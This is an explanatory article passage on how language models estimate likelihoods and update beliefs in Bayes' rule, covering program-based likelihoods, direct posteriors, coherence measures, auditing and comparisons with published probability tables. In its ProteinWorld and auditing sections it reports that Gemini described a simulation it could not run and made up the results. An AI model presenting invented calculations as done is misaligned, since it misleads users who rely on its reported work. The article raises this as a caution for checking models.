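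With hard rules, the system scored 6.55 out of 8 on the final arrangements in Zendo, compared with 5.26 for people and 4.60 for a language model alone. In a second game, about which objects set off a machine, the system solved 35 per cent of the puzzles perfectly and the language model alone solved none. With fuzzy rules, the system's score in Zendo fell to 5.35, but the system behaved much more like a person. It explained 57 per cent of the variation in people's accuracy across rules and types of arrangement, compared with 10 per cent with hard rules.

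Zendo's hidden rules have no exceptions, so hard rules were the correct assumption for winning the game. But the researchers had to supply that assumption, and it changed the score by more than a point out of eight.

### Turning hits and misses into a likelihood

In *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code*, Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues (2026) make the program part of the explanation. Each explanation is a sentence paired with Python code. The sentence's length determines the prior, and the code determines the likelihood. In one task, the learner sees lists of numbers turned into other lists and has to work out the procedure. For T examples, the likelihood is a product with one factor per example:

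(1 − θ)/T if the program's output matches the example, and θ/T if it doesn't

Here θ is the probability that an example is mislabelled, which the researchers first set to 0.01. T is the same for every explanation, so it cancels when we compare two of them.

Suppose somebody records five mornings when their computer is slow and considers two rules. Rule A is that the computer is slow when more than 20 browser tabs are open. Rule B is that it is slow when the room is above 30°C.

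| Morning | Tabs | Room | Computer | Rule A predicts | Rule B predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 25 | 31°C | slow | slow | slow |
| Tuesday | 4 | 22°C | normal | normal | normal |
| Wednesday | 30 | 33°C | slow | slow | slow |
| Thursday | 3 | 32°C | slow | normal (wrong) | slow |
| Friday | 6 | 21°C | normal | normal | normal |

Leaving out T, the likelihoods at an error rate of 0.01 are:

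Rule A: 0.99⁴ × 0.01 = 0.0096

Rule B: 0.99⁵ = 0.951

The likelihood ratio is 99 in favour of the hot room. If the error rate is 0.1 instead, the likelihoods are 0.0656 and 0.590, and the ratio drops to 9. Both rules predict four of the mornings correctly, so the factors for those mornings cancel, and each extra miss divides a rule's likelihood by (1 − θ)/θ. With three extra misses, the ratio would be about 970,000 at the lower error rate and 729 at the higher one.

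The error rate also determines how much simplicity matters. In a task about categories of numbers, the 2026 study's prior falls by a factor of about 2.7 for every extra word. Avoiding one miss then justifies up to four extra words at an error rate of 0.01, but only two at 0.1.

With five new proposals per example, the system matched people's accuracy across 250 list procedures better than a specialised search through up to 500,000 programs did. The programs can therefore be useful even when the language model suggests only a few candidates.

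An error rate of zero makes sense when the explanation is a program and the examples are reliable. In *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors*, Chan and Cotterell (2026) use a zero error rate to recover a program from examples of its inputs and outputs, so a single mismatch eliminates a candidate. Their method was up to 22 percentage points more accurate than a language model agent working alone. This is the best case for computing the likelihood outside the language model, because the likelihood is exact. The method's accuracy was still limited by its prior, which came from a poorly calibrated language model.

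Code can also measure how specific an explanation is, which can't be done by counting the examples it fits. *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (Ellis, 2023) describes an earlier system of this type and uses a game in which the player sees numbers from a hidden category, such as 16, 8, 2 and 64. "Powers of two" and "even numbers" both fit all four. A program can list the members of each category up to 100, which gives seven powers of two and 50 even numbers. If the examples are random members of the category, each has a probability of 1/7 under the first explanation and 1/50 under the second. The four examples together are therefore (50/7)⁴, or about 2,600, times as likely under "powers of two". Ellis's formula also includes a small probability that a number comes from outside the category, which barely changes this ratio.

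### Verbalized Particle Posterior

*Verbalized Particle Posterior* (Zhang, Lian and Li, 2026) uses prompts rather than code as explanations. For example, a prompt might say that a sequence of four numbers belongs to class 1 if its sum is even. Llama-3-70B, an open model that Meta released in 2024, reads the prompt with each input and writes a prediction. The likelihood is the product of 0.95 for each correct label and 0.05 for each wrong one, so changing one label from correct to wrong divides the likelihood by 19. When the prediction is a number, the logarithm of the likelihood falls by half the squared error. The method needs only the written predictions, not token probabilities.

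The method keeps ten explanations at a time and comes in two versions. In the first, Metropolis–Hastings, the model is given an explanation's mistakes on ten examples and proposes a revision. A revision with a higher likelihood always replaces the original, and one that makes one more mistake than the original has a 1 in 19 chance of replacing it. The second version, sequential Monte Carlo, weights the explanations by their likelihoods on the latest 40 examples. When a few explanations hold most of the weight, it replaces low-weight explanations with copies of high-weight ones. For new cases, the method combines the explanations' predictions by vote, or by averaging if they are numerical.

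Zhang and colleagues compared this with Verbalized Machine Learning, an earlier method that keeps one explanation and accepts every revision. The table's first four rows give the percentage of correct labels, and the last three give mean squared error, where lower is better.

| Task | Earlier method, one run | Earlier method, five runs combined equally | Metropolis–Hastings | Sequential Monte Carlo |
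|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even sum | 87.2 | 67.2 | 90.6 | 100 |
| Contains a zero | 78.3 | 91.1 | 100 | 100 |
| Two circles | 97.5 | 98.3 | 100 | 100 |
| Two clusters | 80.0 | 99.2 | 98.3 | 98.3 |
| Straight line | 8.68 | 4.54 | 1.00 | 2.43 |
| Polynomial | 74.77 | 28.31 | 9.02 | 3.10 |
| Sine wave | 5.02 | 2.58 | 0.93 | 0.40 |

The even-sum task best shows what the likelihood contributes. In every group of five runs of the earlier method, at least one run found a rule that was right on all the test cases, but the wrong rules outvoted it. Weighting by likelihood solved this problem even though the values 0.95 and 0.05 are arbitrary, so a crude likelihood can evidently be good enough to pick out the right rule.

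However, the averages come from only three repetitions on small artificial datasets. Results also varied widely between experiments in the paper, with the Metropolis–Hastings version with ten explanations scoring 90.6, 97.2 and 75.6 per cent on the even-sum task in three of them. Zhang and colleagues found that accepting every revision lowered accuracy by 22 points, about the same as the gap between the best and worst of these scores. The method also took about 15 times as long as one run of the earlier method.

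The weights aren't exact posteriors either. The researchers can't calculate the prior probability that the model assigns to a whole explanation, so they leave the prior out when deciding whether to accept a revision.

### Whether the model applies the rule correctly

When a language model makes the predictions, a miss may mean that the explanation is wrong or that the model misapplied it. Suppose the true rule is complicated and the model applies it correctly 90 per cent of the time. The model's predictions will then miss about four examples out of 40. A simpler, false rule that the model always applies correctly might miss only three, and the formula would favour it by 19 to 1. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that weak arithmetic causes this kind of problem, and they recommend their method for classification and finding rules rather than for precise numerical prediction.

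Models misapply rules that they can state. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that seven models defined concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time but often then failed to apply them. In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026), researchers gave Llama-3.1-70B, a close relative of Zhang's model, a procedure for checking whether every number in a sequence is positive. The procedure helped with shorter sequences, but accuracy still collapsed as the sequences grew.

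The best current models would probably have no trouble with a rule that simple, but harder rules still cause problems. In *DeonticBench* (2026), frontier models did poorly on difficult cases involving written rules about American taxes, airline baggage, immigration and housing. *RuleWeaver* (2026) found that models had particular trouble with exceptions to rules, although it switched off reasoning modes where possible.

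A correct prediction can also mislead. *Beyond Prediction* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which models often predicted new examples correctly without inferring the rule behind them. Suppose a model is given the rule that the computer slows down in a hot room, but it predicts "slow" because 30 tabs are open. The prediction then counts as evidence for the hot-room rule, even though it came from the model's prior knowledge of browsers.

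One argument for computing the likelihood in code is that a program applies a rule the same way every time, however long the list. *ARCANA* (2026), which is about grid puzzles, uses code for this reason and because rules stated in words are often ambiguous. Errors are then most likely to enter when the rule is translated from words into code.

Parab, Lu and colleagues tested this approach with GPT-4o on 100 list procedures in *Analysis of Error Sources in LLM-based Hypothesis Search for Few-Shot Rule Induction* (2025). When the model had found the correct rule and kept it in its shortlist, the resulting programs solved a new example 95.9 per cent of the time. When it had never found the correct rule, the programs still solved the new example 37 per cent of the time.

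Some of those successes were probably luck, because each test used only one new example. GPT-4o also saw the known examples while writing the programs, and could revise a program up to three times after an error. A program written this way may fit the data better than the sentence it is supposed to translate, so its correct predictions are weak evidence for the sentence. The translator should see only the sentence, as in Ellis's system, so that the score measures the sentence itself. The 2026 language-and-code study instead avoids the problem by counting the program as part of the explanation, but readers then have to check that the words describe what the code does.

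Some explanations can't be translated into code. *ARCANA* acknowledges that some of its own rules are hard to express that way. Piriyakulkij and colleagues (2026) had the same problem with a shopping assistant that asks customers questions to find out which product they want. No simple program can decide whether a particular shampoo fits a customer's answer, so the system gets the likelihood from a language model instead of computing it outside the model.

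### Where the error rate comes from

For a single observation, the error rate sets the likelihood, and the formula doesn't determine what that rate should be. One example rule is that a computer is slow if its fan has failed and normal otherwise. With an error rate of 0.01, the probability of a slow computer is 0.99 with a failed fan and 0.01 with a working one, a ratio of 99. The central values from the Zendo study give 0.7 and 0.1, a ratio of 7. The true probabilities in the original example were 0.90 and 0.30, a ratio of 3.

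One could fit the error rate to data. This would work well with records like those of the 1,000 computers in the original example, but anyone with such records already has the likelihood and doesn't need the formula.

The studies of human learning fit the rate to people's behaviour instead. Ellis did this, and so did Piriyakulkij and colleagues (2026) after starting from 0.01. In *Learning Mental Models From Unreliable Evidence*, Qin, Gao and colleagues (2026) fitted a separate rate for each of 100 children trying to open locked boxes with a set of keys. A child may blame a stiff lock when a key fails, so a failure the rule didn't predict only lowers the rule's likelihood, while an unexpected success eliminates the rule. Allowing for this improved the match with the children's behaviour.

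These rates are useful to psychologists because they describe how much people trust surprising evidence. They don't measure how often a rule actually fails. For example, a child who blames every failure on the lock may be wrong about locks.

Another reply is to average over many possible error rates, as Piriyakulkij and colleagues (2024) do for fuzzy rules. If every rate from 0 to 1 is equally probable for each rule in the five-morning example, the average likelihood is 1/30 for the browser tabs and 1/6 for the hot room, so the ratio is 5. This method still requires choosing a range of rates, though not a single rate.

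The same five mornings have now given ratios of 99, 9 and 5. All three favour the hot room, so any of them is enough to choose between the two rules if their priors are similar. The difference matters much more to someone who needs to know how confident to be, or whose prior strongly favours the browser tabs. If the tabs start out 20 times as probable as the hot room, a ratio of 99 makes the hot room more probable, but a ratio of 9 or 5 leaves the tabs more probable.

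### Explanations without a checkable prediction

Suppose a government minister resigns. One commentator blames ill health, and another blames a scandal that is about to come out. Both explanations predict the resignation, so each scores one hit, and the likelihood ratio is 1 whatever the error rate. But ministers facing a scandal may be far more likely to resign than ministers who are ill, and counting hits leaves this out.

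A good investigator would look for further predictions. If the minister is ill, there may be hospital appointments and missed votes, and if there is a scandal, a newspaper may report it within weeks. This can settle the matter when one explanation makes a definite prediction that the other doesn't.

Usually the predictions are less definite. Some ill ministers never miss a vote, and some healthy ones miss many. To use a missed vote as evidence, somebody has to estimate how probable it is under each explanation, which is the original problem. Using a single error rate would also give a missed vote as much weight as a published diagnosis. Fitting separate rates would require records of many similar resignations, which may not exist. A program could simulate the minister's decision thousands of times, but its author would first have to decide how probable each step was.

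Explanations like these also tend to involve things that nobody has observed, such as an undisclosed illness. Piriyakulkij and colleagues (2024) say that their system can't propose unseen objects, only unknown regularities among visible ones. A language model can easily suggest an undisclosed illness, but without records or a program, it would also have to estimate the probability of a missed vote given that illness.

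## The case for asking the model for its updated belief instead

Someone who wants to know why a minister resigned could give a language model the missed votes, the newspaper reports and the resignation letter, and ask how probable it is that the cause was ill health. The answer is a posterior, and nobody has to state a likelihood, such as how often ill ministers miss votes. The main argument for this approach is that the likelihood is the weak point of the other two methods. A language model may get it wrong, and a formula needs an error rate that somebody has to choose.

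### How small errors build up

Bayes' rule multiplies the likelihood ratios of independent observations, so a small error in each can become a large error in the product. Suppose two explanations, A and B, start out equally probable, and each of 20 independent observations has a probability of 0.24 under A and 0.20 under B. The true ratio is 1.2 per observation, and

1.2²⁰ ≈ 38

so the posterior of A should be about 0.97. Now suppose a model gets the 0.20 right but estimates 0.19 instead of 0.24. Its ratio is 0.95 per observation, and

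0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

which gives A a posterior of about 0.26. Each estimate was off by only 0.05, but the model ends up favouring the wrong explanation.

The final ratio is off by a factor of 107 because the errors all go in the same direction. If the model overestimated the ratio as often as it underestimated it, and by the same factor, most of the errors would cancel, and the final ratio would typically be off by a factor of about 3. But a model that misunderstands how fans affect computers will probably make the same mistake every time. Naive Bayes classifiers built from a model's estimates have the same weakness, because they multiply one likelihood for each feature of a case.

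Real observations often aren't independent either. Suppose five colleagues who share a computer all complain that it was slow this morning. If each complaint counts as a separate observation with a likelihood ratio of 3, the combined ratio is 3⁵ = 243, and the probability of a failed fan rises from 0.01 to 0.71. But the complaints all describe the same slow morning, so together they are no stronger evidence than one complaint, and the probability should be about 0.03. One could ask the model how probable each complaint is given the failed fan and the earlier complaints. That makes every likelihood harder to estimate, though, and Choudhury and colleagues found that adding the earlier answers to the likelihood prompt usually made their 20 Questions player worse. A model that reads all five complaints together could treat them as evidence of a single event.

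Models may also be better at giving an updated belief directly because of the text they learn from. Medical case reports tend to list a patient's symptoms and then give the diagnosis, and people on repair forums describe a fault before anyone identifies its cause. A model could learn from these to infer explanations from observations without learning the likelihoods accurately. Asking a single question also avoids combining a prior from one chat with a likelihood from another, which are often inconsistent with each other.

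However, the advantage disappears if a user asks for a new posterior after every observation and gives the model its last answer as the new prior. If each update multiplies the odds by 0.95 when it should multiply them by 1.2, the error grows exactly as before. To avoid this, the model has to judge all the evidence together.

### The information processing gap

One way to test a model's direct answers is to compare them with what Bayes' rule gives for the model's own numbers. *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian* (Chen, Jörke and colleagues, 2026) does this with a measure called the information processing gap. The idea goes back to Zellner (1988), who described any method of turning a prior and data into an updated belief as an information processing rule. In Zellner's account, a good rule neither loses nor adds information.

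*Coherent Information Deletion* (2026) gives Zellner's formula. The input is the prior and the likelihood, and the output is the updated belief and the plausibility of the observation. If q(H) is the updated probability of each explanation, then

output − input = sum over H of q(H) × [ log q(H) + log P(E) − log P(H) − log P(E|H) ]

By Bayes' rule, log P(H) + log P(E|H) − log P(E) is the logarithm of the correct posterior. The formula therefore simplifies to

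sum over H of q(H) × log [ q(H) / P(H|E) ]

which is the KL divergence of the updated belief from the Bayesian posterior. For the slow computer, a model that gave the correct prior and likelihoods but reported a posterior of 0.40 instead of 0.03 would have a gap of about 0.76.

Chen and colleagues describe their gap as the deviation from Bayes updates. According to Filbry and colleagues, the reference posterior in Chen's study comes from priors and likelihoods that the model supplies for four fixed explanations. The gap therefore measures coherence, and a model with false likelihoods can still have a gap of zero.

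Chen and colleagues tried several ways of getting models to take account of evidence. Some produced almost exactly the posterior that Bayes' rule requires, while others departed from it and seemed to follow a rule of thumb the model had learned. These rules of thumb often did better on the task than exact Bayesian calculation. The researchers conclude that the models' probabilities are misspecified, meaning that they don't describe the world correctly.

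The example of the 20 observations shows how this can happen. With a ratio of 0.95 per observation, exact Bayes gives explanation A a posterior of 0.26. Suppose the same model gives 0.80 when asked directly. Its gap is about 0.63, so the answer is clearly inconsistent with the model's own likelihoods. But the correct posterior is 0.97, so 0.80 is much more accurate than 0.26. A rule of thumb may avoid the errors that Bayes' rule carries from the likelihoods into the posterior.

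In related work, the economists Bervoets, Faure and Renou study a learner whose candidate accounts of how some data arise may all be at least slightly wrong. They identify a way in which such a learner can benefit from breaking Bayes' rule. A learner who mistakenly treats the five complaints about one computer as independent is a simple case, and a habit of updating too little will bring that learner's answer closer to the truth.

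Language models can give very poor likelihoods. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) repeats a 2019 psychology study of judgements about men and women, using GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude. In one part, 99.0 per cent of GPT-4o's likelihood ratios and 95.6 per cent of Claude's were infinite, meaning the model gave the observation zero probability under the alternative explanation. Any prior above zero then implies a posterior of 100 per cent. Most of the models' reported posteriors were 95 per cent or higher, so the models were fairly coherent, but only because their likelihoods were so extreme.

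Chen and colleagues' result is good evidence against taking likelihoods from a language model and multiplying them. It is much weaker evidence against using Bayes' rule with likelihoods from a better source, such as records or a program, because both sides of the comparison used the model's own numbers.

Direct answers can also be worse than calculated ones. *AutoDiscovery* (2025), a paper on a system that searches for surprising scientific findings, includes a case where a model had a strong prior belief in an explanation. When the researchers added experimental evidence and asked for an updated belief, the model's answer dropped to 0.51. When they asked for a belief based on the evidence alone and combined it with the prior by formula, the posterior was 0.74. The model had apparently ignored its prior once the prompt included evidence, which the researchers think is a side effect of training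 models to follow instructions.

### Updating in 20 Questions and ProteinWorld

Filbry and colleagues tested whether models can update correctly over a series of observations. In both of their test environments, the model saw the whole history each time it gave a posterior, so it didn't have to build on its previous answer.

The first environment is 20 Questions with 40 target animals, based on Choudhury and colleagues' version. The model keeps a changing list of candidate animals, and its rescaled ratings of them serve as the posterior. The true probability of each answer for each animal is unknown, so the reference posterior uses the product of the model's own likelihoods for the individual answers.

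The second environment, ProteinWorld, uses invented proteins, so a model can't have read about them. Each of its five worlds has eight classes of protein, eight hidden attributes and six possible experiments. The prompt gives the prior and every probability distribution linking the classes to the attributes and the attributes to the results. The model has to work out which class a protein belongs to. In the simple version, a standard formula gives the likelihood.

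Without reasoning, all five models tested gave posteriors far from the reference after only a few observations in both environments. By the end, they gave the correct answer at least 30 percentage points less probability than an agent that updated by Bayes' rule and chose its own experiments. A small example with four proteins shows a typical error. One experiment gave a result of −1.47, which favours a protein called Xylocorein over one called Nebulase by about 29 to 1. The other two proteins were practically ruled out. The correct posterior for Xylocorein was therefore 0.967, but Google's Gemma 4 31B gave it 0.643, as if the ratio were only 1.8 to 1.

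With reasoning switched on, Gemma gave exactly 0.967. In its written reasoning, it listed the explanations and the prior, put the experimental result into the formula for a normal distribution to get a likelihood for each protein, and then applied Bayes' rule. In the simple version of ProteinWorld, modern reasoning models had a KL divergence close to zero regardless of how many experiments they had seen. The remaining errors occurred when a model made an arithmetic mistake or ran out of its reasoning allowance. The models also often wasted thousands of tokens rechecking a correct answer. In 20 Questions, reasoning helped all three models that could use it, and Gemma 4 31B's answers were mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

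The hard version of ProteinWorld makes the attributes depend on one another in complicated ways, so no simple formula gives the likelihood. The usual solution is a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws many random sets of attributes for each protein and averages how probable the results would be. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised this without a hint, but at first it had no way to run code. In an example with four proteins and two experimental results, it gave these posteriors, shown beside the reference:

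| Protein | Reference | Reasoning and code | Reasoning only | Reasoning, told not to simulate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Somatoplexin | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.85 | 0.00 |
| Glycorectin | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.45 |
| Luminase | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.00 |

When Gemini could only reason, it described a simulation it couldn't run and made up the results. Gemma didn't do this, so not all reasoning models do. When told not to simulate, Gemini reasoned from average values and gave zero probability to two proteins that should have had a combined probability of 0.42. This error is especially harmful in a long investigation, because no later evidence can raise a probability of zero. When Gemini could run code, it wrote a correct simulation with a million samples for each protein, and its posterior nearly matched the reference.

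Filbry and colleagues conclude that strict systems like BED-LLM, which control how a model's probabilities combine, may no longer be necessary for modern reasoning models. They found that models got comparable results when they did the whole update themselves.

But the successful models still used likelihoods, as the other two approaches do, even though the user asked only for a posterior. Gemma calculated a likelihood for each protein as it reasoned, and Gemini wrote a program to calculate them. The case for asking directly is therefore partly a case for letting a capable model choose how to do the calculation.

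Neither environment tests whether a model's likelihoods are accurate. The 20 Questions experiment tests whether they are coherent with the model's posterior. Suppose a model wrongly assigns a high probability to penguins flying. If the answer to "Does it fly?" is no, the reference posterior, which is calculated from the model's own likelihoods, will make a penguin very improbable, and the model will match it perfectly if its posterior contains the same mistake. ProteinWorld has an external standard, but the prompt supplies all the distributions, so it tests whether the model can do the calculation. Someone asking about a slow computer needs the model to estimate correctly that 30 per cent of computers with working fans are slow, and a model could do very well in both environments without being able to make such estimates.

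### Updating without the likelihoods in the prompt

A September 2026 study gives reason to doubt that reasoning alone solves the problem. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) tested reasoning models on a series of biochemical experiments, and used a property of Bayesian updating that one can check without knowing the likelihoods. If beliefs are rational, nobody can predict from them which way they will move next. For the slow computer, the probability of a failed fan will rise to 0.0294 if the computer turns out to be slow and fall to 0.0014 if it doesn't, and the average is

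0.306 × 0.0294 + 0.694 × 0.0014 ≈ 0.01

which is the prior. If high beliefs tend to fall and low ones tend to rise, the model is giving new data too much weight. The researchers found this kind of overreaction. The first set of results overwrote most of the prior, and later updates were closer to rational. This fits the *AutoDiscovery* example, but it's the opposite of what one would expect from a model that stubbornly sticks to what it has read.

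Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *BayesBench*, studied how beliefs change over longer conversations in seven open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. In the simplest test, a model sees up to 100 tosses of a biased coin and predicts the next one. If every bias is equally probable to begin with, the correct probability of heads is

(heads so far + 1) / (tosses so far + 2)

so after 15 heads in 20 tosses it is 16/22, or about 0.73. Small models often stayed too close to 0.5. Larger ones distinguished the coins better but often went too far towards 0 or 1.

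Some of this may come from how the researchers measured belief. They asked for a prediction of the next toss and read the answer probability of "heads". Wagner and Abend's objection to answer probabilities applies here, since a large model might estimate the coin's bias well and still put nearly all its probability on the more likely answer.

A second test in *BayesBench* measures identifying an explanation separately from using it. The model reads one person's ratings of 50 films, works out which of four types of viewer the person is, and predicts how that person would rate another film. The films have no titles, so the model can't use what it knows about them. The table gives the average distance between the model's probabilities and the Bayesian ones, where 0 means identical and 100 means no overlap.

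| Model | Distance for type of viewer | Distance for new rating |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 3B | 61.4 | 28.1 |
| Llama 3, 8B | 61.9 | 39.7 |
| Llama 3, 70B | 45.4 | 53.0 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3B | 61.3 | 36.7 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | 55.8 | 49.8 |
| Qwen 2.5, 14B | 51.4 | 56.5 |
| Qwen 2.5, 32B | 47.3 | 65.7 |

The largest models were best at identifying the viewer but among the worst at giving probabilities for the new rating. The comparison is slightly unfair because the models were given only the average rating that each type gives a film, while the Bayesian calculation used the full distribution. This explains why no model matched the Bayesian calculation, but not why larger models gave worse probabilities. Large models may again have put too much probability on a single answer.

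The form of the conversation also affected the models' estimates. In one test, models judged whether the writer of a post about a personal conflict was in the wrong, as Reddit readers do. They gave a lower probability that the writer was at fault when they chatted with a simulated version of the writer than when they only read the same facts. Larger models corrected much of this bias as they received more evidence. Since the facts were the same, part of a model's posterior came from the social situation, and someone who saw only the posterior couldn't tell how much.

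*BayesBench* tested only fairly old models and read their probabilities without letting them reason first. Filbry's team found that reasoning makes a large difference, so these results are better evidence about quick answers than about what current models can do.

Models may also contain better estimates than the ones they report. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) studied three open models in simple two-player games, a version of poker, and a party game called The Chameleon. In The Chameleon, every player but one knows a secret word. Each player gives a one-word clue, and then they all vote on who doesn't know the word. A model has to update its belief about the other players after each clue.

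The researchers measured that belief both by asking the model directly and by training a probe, a simple linear model, to predict the right answer from the model's internal activity. In four of five tasks, including identifying the chameleon, the probe was more accurate than the model's stated belief. The exception was guessing the secret word, where the researchers had to use a cruder probe. A user who asks the model for its posterior may therefore get a worse answer than a probe could extract from its internal activity.

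The estimates also became less Bayesian as the games went on. Sobotka and colleagues adapted Imran and colleagues' coherence measure, which correlates a model's updates with those Bayes' rule requires. In the two-player games, the opponent is one of two types with known habits. If one type plays A 80 per cent of the time and the other 40 per cent, seeing A should double the odds of the first type. The correlation for the estimates from internal activity fell to less than half its starting value by round 10 in these games, and by turn 3 in poker and The Chameleon. The correlation for the stated beliefs started lower and also fell. The updates were about the right size early on but became too small.

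Large models in *BayesBench* tended to update too much, while these models ended up updating too little, so a user can't correct direct posteriors by always moving them in the same direction.

### Training models on Bayesian updates

If models don't update well by default, one can train them to. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* describes training language models to copy the recommendations of a program called the Bayesian Assistant. The program recommends flights to a user whose preferences it doesn't know, and updates its beliefs each time the user picks one. Models trained this way did better than models trained on the flights the user really preferred, even though the assistant's recommendations were sometimes wrong.

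A likely reason is that the assistant's guesses depend only on the evidence so far. Suppose the user has just picked a flight that was both cheap and short, which doesn't reveal whether price or duration matters more to them. If their next choice is a short, expensive flight, a model trained on that choice learns to prefer short flights after evidence that didn't distinguish the two. Such accidents should average out over enough examples, but the assistant's recommendations don't contain them.

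Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*, examined what these models had learned. Each round has three flights, so guessing would match the assistant a third of the time. A version of Google's Gemma 2 9B trained on the assistant's recommendations matched it 84 per cent of the time, and a version trained on the user's true choices matched it 69 per cent of the time. When the first version disagreed with the assistant, it usually gave much more probability to the assistant's second choice (52 per cent on average) than to the assistant's last (17 per cent). But it put more probability on its top choice than the assistant did. Training a model to copy recommendations can therefore teach it to choose well without making its probabilities accurate.

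*Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (November 2026) also teaches the model which questions to ask. It trains Llama 3.1 8B on records of a small Bayesian program playing puzzles. Each turn, the program updates its belief and asks the question with the highest expected information gain. On a task about working out hidden circuits, the trained model got 97.4 per cent right. The original model got almost none right, and the best result reported for a frontier model was 39.8 per cent.

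This is an impressive result for such a small model, but the method needs a Bayesian teacher that already has the likelihoods. The researchers could write these into a program for flights and circuits, but nobody can do that for why ministers resign. A model trained on flights might learn to update sensibly in general, but it would still need an estimate of how probable a missed vote is if the minister is ill.

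### Auditing a posterior

The most serious practical objection to asking for the posterior is that other people can't easily check it. Suppose a model gives a 0.75 probability that a slow computer has a failed fan. It might have reached that number by ignoring how rare failed fans are, or by treating slowness as very rare in computers with working fans, and a reader couldn't tell which. If the model had instead given a prior of 0.01 and likelihoods of 0.90 for a failed fan and 0.30 for a working one, a technician could compare each with the repair records, and anyone could calculate that they don't give 0.75.

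Separate likelihoods are also easier to reuse. In a repair shop where half the computers have failed fans, the same likelihood ratio of 3 gives a posterior of 0.75. Someone who knows only that the posterior was 0.03 in an ordinary office can't calculate the shop's posterior without also knowing the office's prior.

One reply is that a prior and a posterior are enough to recover the ratio:

implied likelihood ratio = posterior odds / prior odds

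With a prior of 0.01 and a posterior of 0.75, the implied likelihood ratio is 3 divided by 1/99, or 297. A technician who knows that 30 per cent of computers with working fans are slow can see that something is wrong, because the ratio can't be more than 1/0.30, or about 3.3. This check is useful and takes only one extra question. But it doesn't show which likelihood is wrong, and with many pieces of evidence it gives only one ratio for all of them, so the user still wouldn't know whether the model had counted the same event five times.

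Reasoning models can show more of their work. Readers of Gemma's reasoning about Xylocorein can check the likelihood for each protein, and the program Gemini wrote is even easier to check because they can rerun it. Written reasoning without a program is less trustworthy. Gemini also gave a sensible description of the method for its made-up simulation, and users of that model see only a summary of its reasoning. A reader could have approved every step of the description without realising that the model never did the calculation.

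Filbry and colleagues suggest giving models more freedom but having them keep an explicit record of their current beliefs that people can inspect and that carries over between conversations. One version of the training in *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* similarly teaches the model to write down its belief before each action. Such a record would show after which observation the model's belief changed. If it lists the probability of every explanation at every step, a reader can also calculate the implied likelihood ratio for each observation separately, which solves much of the problem with long lists of evidence. However, the recorded beliefs may not be the ones that guide the model's actions. Sobotka and colleagues found that the models often failed to choose the best action according to their own stated beliefs.

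Auditors may eventually be able to check the model's internal activity instead. Tsvilodub and colleagues decoded the prior and the posterior fairly well from the middle layers of the model trained on the Bayesian Assistant. They also partly decoded the change in belief after each choice, which they used in place of the likelihood (the correlation with the true change was 0.59). But they had to train their probes on the assistant's correct beliefs. A question like the minister's resignation has no correct beliefs to train on, so an auditor would have to hope that a probe trained on flights also works for politics.

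## How the model's conditional probabilities compare with known frequencies

A technician with good repair records can check a language model's likelihood estimate against the frequency in those records. Several research groups have made similar comparisons on a large scale, using published probability tables, national surveys and medical data.

### What a fair test needs

A test needs a reference value for P(E|H), and a small sample may give an inaccurate one. If the true probability is 0.90, a sample of ten computers with failed fans will often contain eight or ten slow ones, which would make the reference 0.8 or 1.0. With 100 computers, the typical sampling error would be about three percentage points. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026), which tests models on American health survey data, therefore uses only combinations of characteristics that at least 100 respondents share.

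A test also needs many cases, since a model can get one number right by luck or because the number is well known. And it needs baselines, because an error of 0.2 means little until we know how well a guess would have done. The usual baseline is a uniform guess, which gives every outcome the same probability. A tougher one gives the observation's overall frequency whatever the explanation, like the model that gives 0.306 for every computer.

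### Eighty Bayesian networks

Nafar and colleagues made the largest comparison with published tables. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which arrows point to each variable from the variables it directly depends on, called its parents. Each variable also has a conditional probability table, with one row for every combination of its parents' values. In a network for the slow computer, an arrow would run from the fan to the computer's speed. The table for speed would have two rows, one giving 0.90 slow and 0.10 normal if the fan has failed, and the other giving 0.30 slow and 0.70 normal if it works. When the arrows run from cause to effect, as they do here, the rows contain likelihoods.

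The researchers took eighty Bayesian networks from bnRep, a public collection of more than 200 from academic papers. They gave each model the diagram and short descriptions of the variables, had it fill in the probability tables, and measured the KL divergence between its tables and the originals. As a check, they asked questions with the variable names shuffled, such as how probable it is that "construction time" is true given lung cancer. The models' answers to these were only slightly better than random numbers, so their better scores on the real questions reflect what the questions were about.

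For all the non-reasoning models, which included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, stated probabilities beat the uniform guess, which was the best uninformed baseline. In seven of eight models, asking about each outcome separately worked better than asking for the whole distribution at once. The exception was DeepSeek-V3. The result also held under several changes to the prompt.

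The reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 did worse than their non-reasoning counterparts, although o3 still beat the uniform guess when asked about outcomes separately. Reasoning helped a great deal in Filbry and colleagues' experiments, but there the prompt supplied all the probabilities and the model only had to calculate. Longer reasoning doesn't supply frequencies, such as how often computers with working fans are slow.

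Answer probabilities did worse than any other method, even random numbers. This is partly because the prompt asked only for the most probable outcome, so a model that correctly identifies "slow" as the usual result of a failed computer fan should put nearly all its probability on "slow". Wagner and Abend's coin example has the same problem, and KL divergence heavily penalizes such overconfidence. The researchers gave zero probability to any outcome missing from the 20 candidates the model returned, then replaced zeros with roughly one in a hundred million to keep the divergence finite. If a model gives "slow" a probability of 1 when the truth is 0.90, its divergence is about 2.2 bits, compared with 0.53 for a uniform guess. The result is good evidence against using answer probabilities as likelihoods, but it doesn't show that the models couldn't identify the more common outcome.

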